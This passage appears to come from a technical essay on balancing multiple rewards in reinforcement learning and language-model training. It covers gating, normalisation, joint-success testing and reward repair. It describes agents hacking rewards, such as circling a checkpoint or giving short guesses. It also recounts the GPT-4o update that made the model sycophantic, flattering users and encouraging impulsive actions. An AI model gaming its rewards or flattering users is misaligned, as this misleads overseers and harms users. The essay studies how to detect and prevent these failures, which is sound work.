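With TAG, a wrong short answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive. Reversing the argument in the previous proof shows that solving now earns (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ) more than guessing on average, and that it replaces guessing for any positive λ as long as solving sometimes works. In the maths experiment, TAG cut the length of Qwen3-4B's answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, and pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. With the flawed reward for negative answers, TAG scored 0.632, almost the same as training on correctness alone.

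TAG also has a way to choose which reward should control the gate. The researchers trained the model briefly on each reward alone and chose the one that changed its behaviour least. They reasoned that a reward with an easy shortcut pulls the model towards strange new behaviour. The chosen reward was correctness every time. A developer who already knows which reward defines the task can skip this step.

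Gating also makes adjusting the weights more effective. Liu and colleagues found that, without a gate, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had little effect, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. With the gate, each reduction produced more long answers. Training DeepSeek-R1-7B with the gated reward and GDPO raised its AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 57.7%, but 12.3% of its answers were over the limit, compared with 0.2% without the gate.

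If success comes in degrees, the gate can open gradually. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose main reward, F₁, scores its answer from 0 to 1. The agent's other rewards, such as those for cost and avoiding repeated searches, are multiplied by F₁ × sigmoid(F₁). This multiplier is 0 when F₁ is 0, about 0.31 when F₁ is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F₁ is 1.

A gate would also keep the agent on the grid from circling forever. In the version with the checkpoint at (4,1) and γ = 0.9, suppose the agent receives λ for each visit only when it reaches the goal. Its state must then include a count of its visits. After N visits it arrives on move 8 + 2N, for a return of 0.9⁷⁺²ᴺ × (1 + Nλ). Circling forever earns nothing, so the agent always finishes. It makes exactly one visit if λ is between 0.235 and 0.306. A larger λ leads to more visits, but never more than five. The designer still needs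 a flag to make one visit enough at any high weight.

### Is normalisation enough?

Researchers disagree about whether separate normalisation solves the problem. Ichihara and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) all recommend it, the last for models that classify images. According to that paper, nearly every answer soon earns the reward for correct formatting, which then outweighs accuracy. That explanation is only partly right. A reward that every answer earns adds the same amount to each total and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. If one answer in eight misses the reward, separate normalisation makes that miss count more.

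Much of the disagreement comes from testing different problems. In the translation experiments, the two rewards had different spreads, and the researchers wanted both to count equally. In Li and colleagues' experiments, both rewards were 0 or 1, so there was less difference in scale to correct, and one reward was meant to take priority. Ichihara and colleagues themselves list equal weighting as a limitation when one reward matters more than another, as with safety and style.

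An example with eight answers shows how MO-GRPO can help at first and still fail. One answer is correct and long, four are wrong and short, and three are wrong and long. The correct answer gets 2.65 for correctness and −1 for brevity, a total of 1.65. Each wrong short answer gets −0.38 and 1, a total of 0.62. Ordinary GRPO would give all five the same advantage, so normalisation is a clear improvement here.

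Now suppose training has made short guesses common, and seven of the eight answers are wrong and short. If the one long answer is correct, it gets 2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for brevity, which cancel. If it is wrong, it gets 0 for correctness and −2.65 for brevity. Trying to solve the problem now earns nothing when it works and a large penalty when it fails, just as under ordinary GRPO.

Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which sometimes escapes the trap in their simulations. With ρ = 0.9 and the same starting point as before, training ended in guessing when η was 0.1 but in solving when η was 0.2. In the maths experiments with real models, however, MO-GRPO failed with both the brevity reward and the reward for negative answers.

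Combining normalisation with a gate can create a new problem when the model does well. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, give an example in which all eight answers are correct and one has a brevity score 0.01 below the rest. Correctness doesn't vary, so it has no influence, and normalisation enlarges the difference in brevity until that answer scores −2.47. In a group with four correct short answers and four wrong ones, a wrong answer scores −1.87. A slightly longer correct answer can therefore be penalised more than a wrong answer in another group.

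Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GDPO on maths, programming, instruction following and writing. They used gated rewards for length and, in writing, for quality. Removing the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3 points.

CONCUR keeps these rewards but adjusts their normalised scores just enough that an answer that does better on the main task never gets a lower secondary score than one that does worse. In the default version, all answers with full marks on the task get the same secondary score. CONCUR scored 48.8 in maths, compared with 41.3 for GDPO, and 68.6 in writing, compared with 62.3, although the gain in writing was smaller when a different model judged it.

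In maths, where an answer is either right or wrong, the second condition removes any reward for choosing the shorter of two correct answers. As expected, the length score of correct answers fell during training. This is a problem for a developer who wants short solutions, because the task now dominates the preference, but it suits one who regards brevity as a minor extra.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object to gates for another reason. A gate treats all failed answers alike, even if some are better than others in ways the model could learn from. Their method adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When they conflict, it shrinks the task advantage towards zero but never lets it change sign:

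combined advantage = A_task × [1 − tanh(α|A_pref| / |A_task|)]

Suppose α, the weight of the preference, is 0.5, and a wrong answer has a task advantage of −0.5 and a preference advantage of 2. Adding the task advantage and the weighted preference advantage gives 0.5, which would reinforce the wrong answer, while the formula gives −0.02. Yuan and colleagues report the best results on the main objective in tests across several models and subjects.

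But the guarantee applies only if the task advantage isn't zero. When all the answers in a group are wrong, every task advantage is zero, so the preference alone ranks them. The method then normalises the result again, which cancels α. A short wrong answer to a very hard problem therefore gets as much reinforcement as it would under ordinary GRPO, while a gate would give it none.

### The GPT-4o update

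A conflict between rewards also affected ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it trains its models on many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The sycophantic update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

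OpenAI's early assessment is that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift, though it doesn't blame the ratings alone. The company hasn't published the weights or the training method, so outsiders can't tell whether the new signal varied more than the others or was easier to earn. The second explanation is plausible, since agreeing with a user takes less skill than giving a correct answer that the user may not like.

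OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial with a small number of users, which had gone well. One measure in such trials is the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the training reward.

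## Testing whether an agent serves both objectives

An agent may reach its goal on most trips and follow the preference on many, yet rarely do both on the same trip. A test for domination therefore has to judge single episodes as well as averages. The steps, in order, are:

1. Train one agent on the task alone and one on the preference alone, and write a script that makes the trip the person wants.
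2. Log each objective separately for every episode.
3. Count the episodes that satisfy both.
4. Repeat the test with agents trained at other weights, discount factors and episode lengths.
5. Use the logs to find the likely cause of any failure, and change one thing at a time.
6. Show complete episodes to the person.

### Reference points and separate logs

The two single-objective agents set the ends of a scale for each objective. For the driver who likes the third lane, the task-only agent's time in that lane counts as 0% and the preference-only agent's as 100%. For score, the preference-only agent's result counts as 0% and the task-only agent's as 100%. The dynamic fusion agent of Palattuparambil and colleagues reached 91% for lane time and 92% for score, while the equal mix of rewards reached 3% and 82%.

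An agent that mixes both objectives can score higher on the preference than the preference-only agent. On the navigation map, the equal mix scored 147% on the same scale for time in the preferred region. A score that far above 100% suggests that the preference-only agent needed more training.

For each episode, the log should record whether the agent reached the goal, how often it visited the checkpoint, how many moves it took and how the episode ended. The combined reward alone can be misleading. At λ = 1 on the grid with the checkpoint at (4,1), when an agent switches from the intended trip to endless circling, its combined return rises from 1.04 to 3.45, but its task success falls from 100% to zero.

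The scripted trip helps distinguish a bad reward from bad training. At λ = 1, circling earns more than the script, so the reward favours the wrong behaviour and more training won't help. At λ = 0.1, circling earns 0.345 and the script earns 0.453, so an agent that circles has got stuck on a poor solution.

### The joint success rate

The *joint success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent both completes the task and satisfies the preference. Suppose a designer tests two agents on the grid for 100 episodes each, with up to 30 moves per episode. Agent A always visits the checkpoint once and then goes to the goal. Agent B visits the checkpoint ten times in each of 10 episodes, reaching the goal on move 28, and goes straight to the goal in the other 90.

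| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits | 1 | 1 |
| Average moves | 10 | 10 |
| Reached the goal | 100% | 100% |
| Reached the goal after at least one visit | 100% | 10% |
| Reached the goal after exactly one visit | 100% | 0% |

The averages are identical, even for trip length, because each visit adds two moves. Only the last two rows show that agent B ignores the person on nine trips out of ten. The designer should decide before the test which of these rows counts as success. For the driver who likes the third lane, success might mean spending at least 25 of the 50 steps in that lane without crashing.

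Separate success rates only limit what the joint rate can be. If an agent reaches the goal in 80% of episodes and visits the checkpoint in 70%, the joint rate could be anything from 50% to 70%. Average counts are even less informative. The statically fused agent on the navigation map reached its target in 60% of episodes and averaged 3.788 steps in the preferred region. It could have visited the region in every successful episode, or it could have spent about 9.5 steps there in each failed episode and none in the others, for a joint rate of zero. The dynamic agent with the mixed preference averaged 0.268 steps, which does show that its joint rate was no higher than 27%.

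The same distinction exists in multi-objective decision theory. One approach is to average each objective over many episodes and then score the averages. The other, called expected scalarised returns, is to score each complete episode and then average the scores. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends scoring complete episodes when the user's preferences over whole outcomes are non-linear, for example when a second visit adds nothing.

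*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 1.5 points per step on each objective and another averages 1. However, the first policy's combined score in any single episode is zero, which can happen if each episode serves only one objective and the combined score multiplies the two. According to the survey, averages make sense when rewards build up over many episodes. If each episode serves a different user, such as a patient who receives one course of treatment, the score within each episode matters.

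A weighted sum cannot express this difference. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* notes that the two approaches lead to the same policies when the user's score is linear. Without discounting, any weighted sum of visits and goals gives agents A and B the same total. A designer who wants to train for joint success can instead give the goal reward only if the checkpoint flag is true.

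The test also needs enough episodes to estimate the joint rate precisely. A measured rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 episodes and about 7 with 20. Results from separate training runs should be listed in separate rows, because an average can hide differences between the agents. Near a switching point, for example, half the runs might produce agents that circle and half might produce agents that ignore the checkpoint.

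### Sweeping the weight, discount factor and episode length

An agent that passes at one setting can fail at the next. The table shows the returns on the grid at λ = 0.15 for an agent that sees only its position and always makes the same choice in the same cell.

| γ | Time limit | Straight to the goal | One visit, then the goal | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | **0.082** | 0.076 | 0.070 |
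| 0.9 | 20 | 0.478 | **0.486** | 0.422 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.478 | 0.486 | **0.514** |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.932 | 1.058 | **1.076** |

The best policy for the same weight may ignore the checkpoint, make the intended trip or circle, depending on the other two settings. A designer who tested only the settings in the second row would conclude that the weight works. Each row needs a newly trained agent, because an agent that cannot see the time won't change its choices when the time limit changes.

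Sweeping the weight λ also shows how much error in the learned reward the agent can tolerate. In the second row, one visit is best only for λ between 0.139 and 0.180, so at λ = 0.15 a learned reward that overrates a visit by 25% is enough to make the agent circle.

### Signs of domination and first repairs

| Sign in the logs | What it suggests | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Many visits per episode, or arrival on the last possible move | The agent can collect the preference reward repeatedly | Add a flag and reward only the first visit |
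| Time runs out with few visits | Waiting earns reward, or two fused policies pull in opposite directions | Remove the reward for waiting, or switch the preference off after the first visit |
| Time runs out beside a forbidden state | The penalty exceeds the value of the goal | Replace the penalty with a limit on entries |
| Episodes end early without success | Failure saves the agent from further penalties | Make failure cost more than it saves |
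| Combined reward rises while task success falls | The preference outweighs the task | Give the preference reward only after success |
| Full task success but no visits | The weight is too low, or no weight selects the wanted trip | Compare the scripted trip's return with those of the alternatives |
| Behaviour flips between neighbouring weights | The wanted trip never has the highest total | Change the preference term, not the weight |

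If an agent ends episodes early to avoid the step penalty, the size of that penalty determines how large a failure penalty is needed. An agent that loses 1 point per move loses 100 points by wandering for 100 moves but only 5 by failing on the fifth. A failure penalty of more than 95 points removes the advantage of failing early. In language models, the equivalent of falling task success is usually that accuracy falls as answers become shorter, and the first fix is again a gate.

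The designer should rerun the whole test after each repair, because fixing one problem can expose another. For example, adding a flag may stop the agent from circling but reveal that the weight was also too low.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Sometimes the designer can see that an agent behaves badly but can't tell which part of the reward causes it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It keeps the designer's reward, called the *proxy*, and adds a learned correction, g:

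repaired reward = proxy reward + g(state, action, next state)

The method also needs a *reference policy*, some existing way of acting that is safe but needn't be very good. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this agent and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which is better in each pair of one agent episode and one reference episode.
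4. Retrain the correction on all the answers so far.

The correction has to make the Bradley-Terry model predict the person's choices, and two extra terms limit what it changes. One keeps the correction close to zero for both episodes in a pair that the proxy already ranks correctly. The other keeps it close to zero for the preferred episode in a pair that the proxy ranks wrongly. The correction therefore mostly lowers the reward for bad behaviour and doesn't raise the reward for whatever the reference policy did. Both terms weaken as the person compares more pairs.

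On the checkpoint grid with λ = 1 and 20-move episodes, the trained agent circles and earns 2.81. If the reference policy makes the wanted trip, it earns 1.04, so the proxy gives only a 15% probability that the person will prefer the reference. The correction can fix this by penalising the step from the checkpoint back down to (4,0), which occurs only in the circling episode. With a penalty above 0.70, the reference episode scores higher than the circling one. The agent may then circle through another neighbouring cell, which the next round can also penalise.

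On an open grid, this could eventually stop the circling without a flag, because every loop includes at least one move that the intended trip doesn't need. If the agent has to leave the checkpoint through the cell it came from, the trip needs every move in the loop, so the state must include a flag.

The choice of reference policy also matters. If it goes straight to the goal, the person will reject circling, and the correction may remove the checkpoint's value altogether. The agent then also takes the direct route, and further comparisons give no reason to restore that value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which the agent finds a policy that is better than the reference but not the best. The person's answers then agree with the reward, so the reward doesn't change.

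### What the repair experiments found

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks whose rewards earlier work had shown to be faulty.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Steps per episode | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost | 192 | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin | Puts financial cost before health | 5,760 | 1,521 |
| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 300 | 361 |
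| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered at a sprinkler | 100 | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR had clearly outperformed every competing method on three tasks and matched the best one on the traffic task. With more comparisons, it matched or beat all of them and outperformed the reference policy on every task. Each result averages only three training runs. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the more sensible ones, apparently because it still provided enough different behaviour to compare.

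The tomato task resembles the checkpoint problem because the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. Another method learned its reward from scratch, using 1,800 comparisons in which more tomatoes were always better. The learned reward favored entering a tomato cell, and the agent stayed in one. PBRR avoided this, probably because its proxy already rewarded watering correctly and was wrong only about the sprinkler.

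*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but its method compares the agent's episodes with one another. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a version of it on the tomato task, the agent stayed near the sprinkler and never discovered the tomatoes in the other half of the grid. A reference policy provides the contrast that the agent's own episodes lack.

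Independent evidence supports asking about the agent's current behaviour. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that common methods often ask about clips from situations the agent no longer encounters. Their method asks only about recent behaviour. Learning got worse on simulated walking tasks when 20% or 50% of the clips came from the agent's whole history instead.

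PBRR's main guarantee is that the repaired agent will eventually do at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover everything either policy might do, and people who judge by regret without making mistakes. The last assumption has some support for short clips. In the earlier experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule for comparing paths and asked how often they agreed with it. People taught regret averaged 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those taught partial return averaged 4.2. It is unclear whether people judge whole episodes by regret.

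In the experiments, a program answered the comparisons instead of people. It compared the true total rewards, with some random noise, because calculating regret took too much computation. The number of comparisons would also be a problem for people. At ten seconds each, a single round of the lockdown task would take more than 17 hours.

A repaired reward needs another test if training continues for more steps than were used during the repair. In the insulin task, new agents trained well beyond that point eventually performed worse. The researchers recommend keeping to the original number of steps.

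### How far simulated feedback can replace people

Simulated feedback is common in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-based algorithms with people other than themselves.

Studies that used both simulated and human feedback usually found similar results with each. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents averaged 78.6 with simulated feedback and 75.5 with human feedback, but on one walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *MENTOR* (2024) reports a 10% to 20% disparity between human and simulated labels but comparable learning speeds.

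Agents can also learn better from people's answers than from a program's. On most robot tasks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones. On one task they were clearly better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips where the robot stood upright. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one existing method performed much worse with a program's answers than with people's, and warned against treating the two as interchangeable.

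The rating experiment in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* suggests why average performance can look similar even when judgements differ. Eight people rated clips of simulated robots, using between 4 and 12 rating levels. Unlike a program, they often gave different ratings to clips with nearly equal task rewards. Agents trained on their ratings were still only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. But the participants had read instructions describing good behaviour, including that staying near the target was better than reaching it several times, and such instructions bring people's ratings closer to the program's.

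Programs can also imitate some human weaknesses. *B-Pref* (2021) provides simulated teachers that answer inconsistently, give more weight to the end of a clip or sometimes choose the wrong clip. A test with error-free answers can be too easy, because errors can greatly reduce an agent's success. On a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues found that an existing method succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 2% when 15% were wrong. With a correction added to a simple hand-written reward, the success rates were 99% and 46%. Ibarz and colleagues give high sensitivity to labelling errors as one reason why human feedback did worse than a program's feedback in Montezuma's Revenge.

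These results do not show that a simulated score captures a personal preference. In these studies, people mostly judged a task that the researchers had defined, and the researchers could check the result against a known reward. Someone who wants a robot to pass the front desk has no known reward, and if a program counted visits, the robot could raise its score by circling the desk.

Simulated feedback is therefore most useful for finding mechanical failures before anyone spends hours answering questions. For the final check, the person should judge whether each of a set of complete, randomly chosen episodes from the finished agent is acceptable. If they accept all of 30 such episodes, the designer can be about 95% confident that the person would accept at least 90% of the agent's episodes.
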